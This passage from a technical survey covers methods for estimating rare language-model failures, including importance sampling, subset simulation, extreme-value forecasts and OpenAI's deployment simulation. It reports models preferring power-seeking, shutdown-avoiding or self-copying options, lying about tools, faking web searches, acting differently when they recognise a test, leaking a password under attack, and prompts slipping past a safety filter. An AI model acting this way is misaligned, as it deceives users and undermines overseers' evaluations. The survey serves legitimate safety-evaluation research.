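The results may also overstate how easy natural behaviours are to find. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow fine-tuning changes a small part of a model, which may make its effects easier to find than those of a behaviour that arose gradually during training. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, found side effects in models built with the same invented-document method. One such group of Qwen3-14B models gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, compared with 1% for the original model. An auditor might notice that something was wrong with such a model without understanding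 the implanted behaviour. A method that fails on AuditBench is therefore a poor choice for real audits, but one that succeeds still needs to be tested on behaviours that were not implanted.

### When to test again

A model from a new pretraining run needs the full suite and a new search for triggers. Chang and colleagues found that models from the same pretraining run failed on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.98, but the correlation fell to 0.81 between models from separate runs on the same data. Triggers found in earlier runs are still useful, but they won't cover everything in the new one. A fine-tuned model also needs the full suite, even if the fine-tuning data looks harmless.

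Evaluators should compare a compressed model with the original on the same prompts and include a nearly exact copy of the original as a control. Checking accuracy is not a substitute for this comparison. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B kept its accuracy on medical questions better than any other model tested at 4 bits, but its refusal rate on unethical medical requests fell from 37.3% to 30.7%. When the harness changes, evaluators should repeat every test in which the model acts as an agent. They should also test hosted models on a schedule, since the provider may change the service without announcing it.

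For smaller updates, evaluators can rerun the known triggers and a random sample of the other prompts. Rerunning the triggers tests whether a known fault remains, and takes few runs if the old version failed on them nearly every time. Finding no failures in the random sample is much weaker evidence that a rare fault is gone, because this would often happen even if the update had changed nothing.

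## Estimating rates too low to count

Counting becomes impractical for a behaviour that appears once in 100,000 runs. Reducing the standard error to a fifth of the rate would take about 25 cases, which means 2.5 million runs for one prompt or 750 million for 300 prompts. Tests of ordinary size nearly always find no cases, and Wu and Hilton (2024) note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that a count of zero can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

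Indirect methods collect data where the behaviour, or something close to it, is common, then use that data to estimate the original model's rate. They need far fewer runs than counting but require more assumptions.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling uses an altered version of the model that shows the behaviour more often. Evaluators send the prompt to the altered model k times, and a judge marks each run, with h = 1 if it shows the behaviour and h = 0 if it does not. They then weight each run x by how likely the original model was to produce it, compared with the altered one:

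w(x) = P_original(x) / P_altered(x)

estimated rate = (1/k) · Σ w(xᵢ) · h(xᵢ)

A model's probability for a whole run is the product of its probabilities for the individual tokens, so the weight is a product of ratios, one per token. If the original model is 2% less likely than the altered one to choose each of 300 tokens, the weight is 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.002.

Suppose half of the altered model's runs show the behaviour, and those runs have a mean weight of 0.002. The estimated rate for the original model is 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

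This estimate is unbiased if the altered model can produce every misbehaving run that the original can, because multiplying P_altered(x) by the weight then gives P_original(x) for each of those runs. Its precision depends on how much the weights vary. The table compares three ways to estimate a rate of 0.1% from 500 runs.

| Source of the 500 runs | Standard error, as a share of the rate | Ordinary runs needed for the same precision |
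|---|---|---|
| Original model, plain counting | 141% | 500 |
| Altered model, every misbehaving run weighs 0.002 | 4.5% | 500,000 |
| Altered model, 1% of misbehaving runs weigh 0.2 and the rest almost nothing | 63% | 2,500 |

In the last row, the 500 runs have an 8% chance of including none of the heavy ones. The evaluators would then estimate a rate close to zero, and nothing in the data would show that the heavy runs were missing.

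Longer answers require more runs. If the logarithm of the weight follows a bell curve and its variance increases by 0.01 with each token, the number of runs needed grows by a factor of about exp(0.01 × tokens). This factor is about 20 for a 300-token answer and 22,000 for a 1,000-token answer.

### How well the reweighted estimates match the counts

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* made altered models by shifting the original's internal activity towards the behaviour, with an adjustable strength. A stronger shift produced more harmful answers, but they were less like the original's, so the weights varied more. To keep the two models close, the paper blended some of the original's token probabilities into the altered model's. The original could also take over after the opening tokens. From that point the two models are identical, so the rest of the answer leaves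 the weight unchanged. The paper chose the settings that gave the least variable estimates on a tenth of the requests.

They then compared 1,000 reweighted runs with 10,000 ordinary ones on each of the 313 harmful requests they had used for repeated sampling. Most estimates were close to the counts. Overall, they report matching the brute-force counts with 10 to 20 times fewer runs, and estimating probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 runs. They also tested two models on 20 leading questions meant to draw out flattery and 20 meant to draw out invented facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as counting at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer behaviour.

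The evidence is good for rates around 1 in 1,000 but much weaker below that, because the counts used as the reference are unreliable there. One harmful answer in 10,000 is consistent with any rate from about 0.0003% to 0.06%. The researchers also left out requests with a count of zero, so requests with the lowest rates entered the comparison only when their counts happened to be high. At a true rate of 1 in 100,000, about 10% of samples of 10,000 answers would include a harmful answer, and each of those samples would overstate the rate at least tenfold.

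Importance sampling also magnifies some judging errors. The weights of all the altered model's runs average 1. In the example with a rate of 0.1%, the misbehaving half has a mean weight of 0.002, so the clean half must have a mean weight of about 2. If the judge wrongly flags one typical clean run in a sample of 500 runs, the estimate rises by 2/500, or 0.4 percentage points, four times the true rate. Reviewers should therefore check the flagged runs with the largest weights first.

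The altered model may also misbehave differently from the original. Suppose the original gives harmful answers in 0.1% of runs by complying directly and in another 0.1% by writing fiction, but the altered model almost never writes fiction. Most estimates would then be about 0.1%, half the true rate. The method remains unbiased only because a rare fictional answer would get an enormous weight and push the estimate far too high.

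Outside testers usually can't use this version of the method, because altering a model's internal activity requires access to its parameters. The experiments covered single answers from models that don't write out their reasoning first. The researchers propose extending the method to reasoning models and to conversations with a simulated user, but each additional token or turn can make the importance weights more variable.

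### Subset simulation

Au and Beck published subset simulation in 2001 for estimating small failure probabilities in engineering. It needs no altered model, but the judge has to give a graded severity score. The method reaches a severe event F_m through milder events F₁, F₂ and so on, each of which includes all the more severe ones:

P(F_m) = P(F₁) · P(F₂ given F₁) · … · P(F_m given F_m₋₁)

Suppose evaluators want the probability that a random prompt leads to an answer of at least 6,000 tokens. They would proceed as follows:

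1. They send 1,000 random prompts and find the length that the longest 10% of answers reach, say 500 tokens.
2. They keep those 100 prompts and make small random changes to them, accepting a change only if the new answer also reaches 500 tokens. They also reject some changes that make a prompt less likely, so that the prompts still follow the original distribution. They continue until they have 1,000 prompts again.
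3. They repeat the process with higher thresholds. The longest 10% of the second batch reach 1,000 tokens, and the longest 10% of the third reach 2,200.
4. In the fourth batch, 20% of answers reach 6,000 tokens.

The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000.

This takes 3,700 runs, because each batch after the first reuses 100 results. An ordinary sample of that size would have a 48% chance of containing no such answer. If the runs within each batch were independent, the standard error would be about 18% of the estimate, and plain counting would need about 160,000 runs to match it. The real error is larger, because each later batch is derived from only 100 prompts, so its members resemble one another.

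### RARETRAP

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply subset simulation to language models with a system called RARETRAP. They needed prompts that a program could change slightly and whose distribution the program could reproduce. RARETRAP draws 200 random numbers and converts them into 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a small surrogate model. It sends the resulting text, which is unlike anything most users would type, to the model under test.

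The team tested ten open models for answers of at least 20,000 tokens and for extreme repetition. An answer counted as repetitive if it scored at least 0.99 on the formula 1 − D₂ · D₃ · D₄, where Dₙ is the share of n-token sequences in the answer that are distinct. The team also tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for long answers, using the ordinary customer interface. The worked example closely follows one of these tests. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the thresholds were 492, 1,022, 2,243 and 6,000 tokens, and the estimate was 0.023%.

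These estimates depend heavily on the prompts. The table shows the probability, estimated with two different surrogates, that an answer is at least 20,000 tokens long.

| Model tested | The model itself as surrogate | Qwen3-0.6B as surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

Nemotron-Nano's estimate changed 59-fold, the largest shift in the study, while Mistral's moved in the opposite direction. With Qwen3-0.6B as surrogate, the estimate for Qwen3-14B also changed with prompt length, falling from 1.0% with 20-token prompts to 0.09% with 80-token prompts.

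Eshra and colleagues argue that a new surrogate changes the quantity being measured and that a fixed one allows fair comparisons between models. They also say, rightly, that the results do not estimate how often users would see the behaviour. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate throughout, the rate of long answers ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. These rates rank the models on strange inputs but do not predict how much it would cost to answer an ordinary customer's question.

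The team checked RARETRAP against plain counting in four settings. In all four, the average of five RARETRAP estimates fell within the 95% interval from counting, and the team claims accuracy only for the range of rates it checked. Few of the behaviours were truly rare. In 16 of the 40 tests on open models, at least 10% of the first 200 answers met the threshold, so the team used counting instead. The lowest estimate across the 40 tests was 0.04%.

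### When there are no milder steps

Subset simulation suits response length because an answer has to pass 500 tokens before it can reach 6,000. Many safety failures have no such stages. If a model either refuses a request or complies fully, there are no intermediate answers to select, and the process may select for something else, such as long evasive replies. Part of the increase for Claude Sonnet 4.6 came from getting past the provider's safety filter, which blocked 73% of the initial prompts but only about 30% by the fourth batch.

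A graded judge can also misdirect the search. If it scores one answer far too highly, the search keeps the prompt that produced that answer through every round of selection, and slightly changed copies of the prompt can fill the later batches. Evaluators should read a sample of answers from every batch.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) separates the definition of the event from the score that guides the search, so evaluators can identify the event with a strict yes-or-no judge and use a rougher score to decide where to look. The ideal score would be the probability that a partly written answer will end in the event. But before the first token, that probability is the rate evaluators are trying to estimate, so they have to use an approximation.

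Evaluators can also select among partial answers to a single prompt. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), the original model extends a set of weighted partial answers. The method sorts them into groups and redraws each group at random, favouring answers with more weight. The paper proves that neither extending nor redrawing changes the expected estimate, so a poor choice of groups wastes runs but doesn't bias the estimate.

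### Estimating without finding an example

Sampling methods have to find the behaviour, or something close to it. Wu and Hilton, at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), also wanted methods that could work when nobody can find a single case. Their paper, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, gives the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but anyone can estimate that code's probability by treating the output as random.

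Wu and Hilton use the term low-probability estimation for the general problem of estimating how often a model's output has a yes-or-no property when the inputs come from a precisely defined distribution. They tested a very simple case, in which three small models, with one, two and four layers, read random inputs such as strings of hexadecimal characters, or the words "He screamed:" followed by capital letters. The behaviour they measured was the model giving one chosen token the highest score as the next token. The models always took the highest-scoring token, so all the randomness came from the inputs.

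To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each of eight distributions. For each pairing of model and distribution, they picked 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times per token, too few to estimate such low probabilities by counting.

Two of the four methods used importance sampling, altering the inputs instead of the model. One adjusted the probability of each input token separately, based on how much that token tended to raise the target's score. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs that gave the target a high score.

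The other two methods extrapolated from ordinary runs. The simpler one measured how far the target's score fell short of the highest other score and fitted a bell-shaped curve to the gap. The other, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, split the model's last internal state before its output into two parts and assumed they varied independently. Suppose the target token wins only if both parts are unusually high, and each part is high in 1 run out of 10,000. Both would probably never be high together in a sample of 10,000 runs, but pairing every first part with every second part gives 100 million artificial cases and an estimate of 1 in 100 million. This estimate can be far too low if the parts are not independent. If the second part is high half the time when the first one is, the true probability is 1 in 20,000, or 5,000 times the estimate.

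Both importance-sampling methods beat the decomposition, which beat the fitted curve. The curve was barely better than giving the same best guess for every token. Adjusting tokens separately worked better on the smaller models, and the random walk worked better on the larger ones, perhaps because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

### The winner depends on the penalty

To score an estimate q of a true probability p, Wu and Hilton used

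loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate that is ten times too low gets a loss of 6.7, while one that is ten times too high gets 1.4. An estimate of zero gets an infinite loss, and importance sampling often returned zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's results with a fitted curve before scoring them. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that fitting the curve requires the true probabilities, which evaluators would not have in practice. They propose a loss that stays finite at zero and lets evaluators choose how heavily to penalise estimates that are too low.

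They also tested their own method on the same kind of small models. It resembles subset simulation but makes small changes to the model's internal state instead of its input. When the scoring penalised high and low errors roughly equally, this method beat the decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer one. When the scoring penalised low estimates much more heavily, the decomposition could win because it tended to overestimate.

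Parulekar and Liu conclude that the method should depend on the use, and that one that errs on the high side may be preferable for a cautious audit of catastrophic risks. That is a reasonable way to choose between methods, but an estimate that tends to be high is not an upper limit, and it could still be too low for the next behaviour or model.

The experiments differ greatly from an evaluation suite. ARC acknowledges that a simple filter could block a single dangerous token, and that the serious concerns involve long answers or plans. The inputs were also sequences of independent random tokens, unlike real requests. The results show that researchers can sometimes estimate probabilities far too low to measure by counting, but they don't give evaluators a tested method for behaviours such as deception.

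### Extrapolating from blended models

In a 2026 post, *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri also start from an altered model in which the failure is common, but they measure a series of blends between it and the original. At each step, both models score every possible next token, and the blend uses

blended score = α · original score + (1 − α) · altered score

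At α = 0 this is the altered model, and at α = 1 it is the original. They found that the logarithm of the failure rate falls roughly in a straight line as α rises, where the rate is below about 50%. They fit the line where failures are common enough to count and extend it to α = 1.

For example, if the rate is 10% at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.8, the line reaches 0.1% at α = 1. Extrapolation magnifies small errors. If the test at α = 0.8 used 100 runs and found two failures instead of one, the estimate at α = 1 would be 0.4% instead of 0.1%.

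The straight line has some basis in theory. When a model chooses between only two tokens, the logarithm of the odds is exactly linear in α, and at low rates the odds are almost the same as the rate. A long answer involves many choices, so the line may bend. Suppose the original model can also fail in another way, at a rate of 0.5% that doesn't depend on α. The measured rates would be 10.5% and 1.5%, and extending the line would give 0.21% for the original model, although its true rate is 0.6%.

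Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on Qwen3-4B with harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench. They took the requests that the model had refused in all of 100 runs and divided them into those with at least one compliant answer in 100,000 runs and those with none. Their estimates separated the two groups as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many runs. They measured success by the area under the curve, which depends only on how a method ranks the requests, so the result would be the same if every estimate were ten times too high. The results therefore support using the method to find requests that deserve more testing, but don't establish that its estimated rates are accurate.

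The procedure may also push estimates upwards. It runs each blend up to 100 times, moving towards the original model, and stops at the first blend with no failures. At a true rate of 0.2%, 100 runs will usually show no failure, so that blend adds no point to the line. If a failure does appear, the measured rate is at least 1%, which is five or more times the true rate. Points near the end of the line therefore tend to be too high, which makes the line too flat.

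The method also beat importance sampling, but only a basic version that drew every run from the altered model without tuning it to resemble the original. A comparison with the tuned version would be more informative. The post notes that the method needs a second model in which the failure is common, and that the straight line is an observation that may not hold elsewhere. It also suggests applying the method to entire test pipelines, including multi-turn conversations, but reports no such test.

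### Choosing a method

| Method | Access needed | Bias | Main source of variance | What the judge must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling with an altered model | Token probabilities from both models, and usually the weights to build the altered one | None on average, but most estimates are too low if the altered model rarely fails in the original's way | A few runs with very large weights | Give a yes or no, with almost no false flags on ordinary answers |
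| Subset simulation | Prompts and answers only | Usually small, but tied scores can distort it | Later runs that resemble one another | Give a graded score that rises on the way to the event |
| Extrapolation from internal states | The model's internal activity | Depends on the assumed independence or curve | Too few ordinary runs near the extremes | Nothing in the tests so far, because a formula defines the event |
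| Extrapolation from blended models | Token scores from both models | Depends on the straight line | Small counts in the blends closest to the original | Give a yes or no that is equally accurate for every blend |

A developer with full access who wants the rate for a particular prompt should probably start with importance sampling, which has the best evidence for realistic answers. An outside tester can use subset simulation if the behaviour has a natural scale, such as cost or length. Blending is worth trying as a low-compute way to decide which prompts to run many more times.

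Whichever method they choose, evaluators should first try it on prompts where the behaviour occurs about once in 1,000 runs and compare the result with at least 10,000 ordinary runs. Repeating the whole estimate several times shows how much it varies. With importance sampling, they can also calculate how many equally weighted cases the flagged runs are worth:

effective cases = (Σ wᵢhᵢ)² / Σ (wᵢhᵢ)²

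In the example with equal weights, the 250 misbehaving runs count as 250 cases. If a few runs carry most of the weight, the same 250 may count as only two or three, and the estimate then deserves no more confidence than one based on that many cases. A high count doesn't prove that the estimate is accurate, because the formula can't detect a kind of failure that the altered model never produced.

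## Forecasting deployment from a small evaluation

A test of a few thousand prompts probably doesn't include the ones most likely to cause failures in deployment. Evaluators can extrapolate from the riskiest prompts they have, as Jones and colleagues did in 2025. Or they can run the new model on so many real conversations that the test resembles a small deployment, as OpenAI did in 2026.

### Extending a line from the ten riskiest prompts

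Jones and colleagues forecast Q(n), the elicitation probability that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. In a deployment of n prompts, this is roughly the risk of the worst one. The procedure is as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of m evaluation prompts.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A probability near zero has a very negative score, and a probability of 37% has a score of zero.
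3. Rank the prompts by score, and take i/(m + 1) as the share S of all prompts that score at least as high as the i-th highest.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores: ln S = aψ + b, where a is negative.
5. Set S to 1/n, solve for the score, and convert it back to a probability:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest of many random draws. For a wide range of distributions, the distribution of the largest draw approaches one of three standard shapes. With one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues support the choice of this shape with a loose analogy to how models improve with training, so the main evidence for it is how well it forecasts.

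For example, suppose that in an evaluation of 999 prompts the tenth-highest score is −2.0, the highest is −1.5, and the eight scores between them lie on the line joining them. Then a is about −4.6 and b is about −13.8.

| One prompt in | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 (measured) | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −0.5 | 19% |
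| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 0.0 | 37% |

No test prompt triggered the behaviour in much more than 1% of runs, but among a million prompts the evaluators should expect one that triggers it in over a third of runs. The same line implies that about one prompt in 5.4 million would trigger it more than half the time. To forecast the chance of at least one case, evaluators simulate many prompts by drawing their probabilities at random from the measured ones, using the line for any probability above the highest measured.

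With only ten points, chance could easily shift the estimated slope by 0.15 in either direction. If each tenfold increase in prompts added 0.35 to the score instead of 0.5, the forecast for a million prompts would be 21%. If it added 0.65, the forecast would be 53%.

### Tests on up to 90,000 prompts

The misuse tests covered 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 prompts for each. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability (the worst-query risk) among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For most tests, they measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which they could compute directly from its token probabilities.

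The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a log-normal fit, which uses a bell curve fitted to the scores of all the evaluation prompts. The share of forecasts within a factor of ten was 86% with 900 prompts and a deployment of 90,000.

The forecasts' average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, compared with 2.4 for the log-normal fit. If 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.4 orders on average, a factor of about 2,500. Many of these misses would not have changed a decision about 90,000 prompts, because the probabilities were tiny. But confusing a probability of one in ten billion with one in four million could be serious for a product that answers billions of requests.

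A more realistic test used sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key ingredient or step. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. Using the highest probability in the evaluation as the forecast gave an error of 0.47 orders, or a factor of three. These deployments had at most 10,000 prompts, and the probabilities were much higher than those of a fixed sentence, which left less room for large relative errors.

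Jones and colleagues also tested misaligned choices. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 107 two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, under about 100,000 system prompts for different kinds of assistant. They forecast the highest probability of the misaligned option under any system prompt.

| Forecast | Average error, fitted line | Average error, log-normal |
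|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, single questions | 5 percentage points | 12 points |
| Same, when no evaluation prompt exceeded 50% | 14 points | 18 points |
| Highest combined score on ten questions | 7 points | 6 points |
| Share of system prompts above 50% | about 11-fold | over 10,000-fold |

The second row is the most relevant to a release decision, because in those cases no system prompt in the evaluation had made the model prefer the misaligned option. The line's advantage there was modest. The line was far better at forecasting how many system prompts would cross the 50% threshold, although its elevenfold error is still large. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that answers to two-option questions may not reflect what a model would do in open-ended work.

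Much of the forecasting error probably comes from chance in which prompts are chosen for the evaluation. In the misuse tests, averaging many forecasts from different evaluation sets halved the error in the predicted share of prompts above a threshold, but a developer with only one evaluation set can't do this.

### When the worst prompts are of a different kind

The method assumes that evaluation and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Even if they do, a small evaluation can miss a rare kind of prompt. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested this with toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, by measuring the probability that a reply began with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one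 example, which the researchers chose for its large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for 2,050 others.

They also worked out where such errors come from. Random variation in the ten highest scores usually makes the forecast too high, which may be why about two-thirds of the misuse forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too high. A tail that bends away from the straight line can make the forecast too high or too low. If the evaluation lacks a rare, risky kind of prompt, the forecast will be lower.

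Another experiment, in which the model had to keep a password secret, shows how easily this happens. Prompts built by an automated attack made up 0.32% of the attempts to extract the password. An evaluation of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the evaluation contains none, its ten highest scores all come from milder attacks, and they could lie on a perfect line without showing that a stronger attack exists.

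Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In the password experiment, this cut the squared forecast error about sixtyfold and made leaks much less likely. But the training needs a safeguard, because a model can also become more predictable by behaving badly more consistently. Without the safeguard, the forecast improved while the highest leak probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters.

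*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* used importance sampling to estimate the probability that each prompt produces any harmful answer, rather than one fixed sentence. It used extreme value theory to predict the average and worst risk on unseen requests. This removes much of the dependence on a hand-picked sentence, but the unseen requests still have to resemble the measured ones.

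### Replaying real conversations

Deployment simulation doesn't require fitting a line, because it counts flagged replies on a large sample of real traffic. Williams and colleagues took the openings of de-identified ChatGPT conversations, had a new model reply to them, and measured 20 categories of behaviour. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out business customers, coding products, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so the forecasts may not hold for those groups.

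For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts before the release. It then improved the simulation and froze revised forecasts on 20 April 2026, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective. Across all of them, the median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

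Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual set of deliberately hard prompts, which are past conversations where models misbehaved. They made 27 comparisons, covering nine categories of disallowed content over three releases. In 13 of them, the actual rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of those 13 cases, and the hard prompts did so in 7.

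This is encouraging, but 13 cases are few. In five of them the simulation was right and the hard prompts were wrong, and the reverse never happened. If the two methods were equally accurate, a split this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. Three of the hard prompts' six errors concerned extremism, where they produced no unsafe replies from any model and so predicted no change. Only four of the 13 cases came from GPT-5.4. Over all 27 comparisons, including small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the hard prompts in 16.

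### Where the simulation failed

The simulation did not beat the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The team scored each forecast p against K flagged replies in N conversations with

loss = −[K · ln p + (N − K) · ln(1 − p)] / N

which is lower when the forecast makes the actual count more likely. The simulation had the lower loss in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for five of the categories.

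| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast a threefold rise in lying about tools, which would have been valuable to know before release. It also forecast a steep fall in calculator hacking, a behaviour that began with GPT-5.1 in which the model pretends to search the web, but the rate tripled, to about 21 times the forecast. The average loss depends heavily on the most common behaviours, and the simulation would have come out ahead if only fabricated facts had been excluded. The result is therefore weak evidence that the two forecasts are equally good, but it does not support the claim that the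 simulation is better overall.

The simulation had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. OpenAI reasonably emphasises the large changes because they are the most important to foresee. But nobody knows before release which rates will change, and selecting categories this way guarantees that a forecast of no change will be wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in every one.

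To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so any difference from the actual rate, beyond chance, had to come from the simulation's software. The software caused most of the largest errors, and without its effect the largest remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5. The team suspects that the simulation generated replies through a different system from the live product, and reports that it has since fixed this. Testing the fix will require another set of frozen forecasts.

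OpenAI has kept using these methods. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it again estimated rates of disallowed content on de-identified traffic. For GPT-5.6, it forecast misaligned behaviour on both ChatGPT and internal traffic.

### Zero counts and the detection limit

A forecast of exactly zero has an infinite loss if the behaviour then appears, and its error can't be expressed as a factor. Williams and colleagues therefore replace a count of K in N with

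(K + ½) / (N + 1)

Jeffreys smoothing adds 0.5 to the number of cases and 1 to the number of replies before dividing. The result is the mean of the posterior distribution used to compute the Jeffreys interval. Suppose the behaviour appears in none of 100,000 simulated replies and in three of 100,000 replies from the live product. The smoothed rates are about 0.5 and 3.5 per 100,000, so the simulated rate is too low by a factor of 7.

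Smoothing makes the calculation possible, but the factor depends strongly on the sample size. With no cases in 700,000 simulated replies and 21 in 700,000 live ones, the observed rates are the same as before, but the error is a factor of 43. Adding 1 to each count instead of ½ would give a factor of about 4 in the earlier example and about 22 in this one. Evaluators should publish the raw counts whenever one of them is zero or very small.

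Searching for behaviours that nobody has listed takes more cases, because an auditor has to notice a pattern. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would find any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 live conversations. They allowed for up to ten new behaviours and a 5% chance of missing any of them, so each one could have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. That requires an expected count of about 20, which gives a detection limit of

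20 / 700,000 ≈ 0.00286%

or about one conversation in 35,000. The audit found no new behaviour in GPT-5.4. At a million conversations a day, however, a behaviour just below the limit would still occur almost 29 times daily.

The limit also depends on the auditor never missing a pattern that appears ten times. The only evidence for this is one retrospective audit that found calculator hacking in simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, where the behaviour was fairly common. For behaviours already on the list, OpenAI estimates that the lowest rate it can expect to measure is about 1 in 200,000 messages.

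### When models recognise a test

Both methods can fail if the model behaves differently in tests. Suppose a model classifies 99% of test prompts and 5% of real prompts as tests. It never misbehaves on prompts it classifies as tests, and misbehaves in 1% of other runs. The suite would measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.01%, but users would experience a rate of 0.95%. More test runs would only measure the wrong rate more precisely, and extrapolating from the riskiest test prompts would carry the same error into the forecast.

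Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable different materials are as tests. One copy of GPT-5.2 produced the transcripts, and separate copies judged whether each transcript came from a test and whether the first copy had reasoned about how it was being overseen or scored.

| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
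| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark | 100% | 29% |

The simulated conversations look almost exactly like real ones by these measures, which strongly supports using real openings. The figures don't show how much recognising a test changes behaviour. A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted, and some of the real conversations classified as tests were school assignments. But the team found that reasoning about oversight influenced the model's decisions far more in the tests for scheming and cheating than in simulated conversations.

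Agents are harder to simulate, because an unreleased model can't safely edit live files or send real messages. OpenAI had a second model generate the tools' responses and tested the result on coding work by its own employees. A judge based on GPT-5.4 was given one real and one simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, the judge mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had access to the original run, the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give. Most outside evaluators have no such records, and a better judge might still find differences.

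### When users change

Past conversations can't show how people will use abilities that earlier models lacked, or how attackers will adapt. A simulation also replays only one reply, so it can't show how a user would react to the new model's answer. However, OpenAI saw no meaningful improvement when it tried simulating several turns.

Replacing GPT-5.4's own user conversations with those of GPT-5.2 caused errors of at most about 2.5-fold in the forecasts for GPT-5.4. WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, which are older and less representative, gave an average error across models of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent traffic. The WildChat forecasts still correctly identified, 63.9% of the time, which of two models would have the higher rate. This makes public conversations useful to outside evaluators, but the test covered only OpenAI's models in ordinary chat.

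Rates can also change without a new model. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical behaviour varied more between weeks of one release than between neighbouring releases, possibly in part because OpenAI changed the system prompt. Recent conversations are therefore probably a better basis for a forecast than a long history, and one week of live traffic is a poor check on it.

Such changes could affect extreme-value forecasts much more. When Schwarzer and Niekum took the evaluation prompts only from the mildest family of password attacks and the deployment prompts from the others, the squared error rose from about 3 to 14. They also prove that two sets of prompts can look almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in the far tail, so checking that test prompts resemble real ones on average doesn't make a forecast of the worst case reliable.

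### Choosing between them

| | Extreme-value forecast | Deployment simulation |
|---|---|---|
| What evaluators measure | The probability of the behaviour on each of a few hundred or thousand prompts | One reply to each of hundreds of thousands of conversations |
| What they can forecast | The worst prompt, the share of risky prompts, and the chance of any case | The average rate of each behaviour |
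| Behaviours too rare to appear in the sample | Yes, if prompts show measurable probabilities and the line holds | No |
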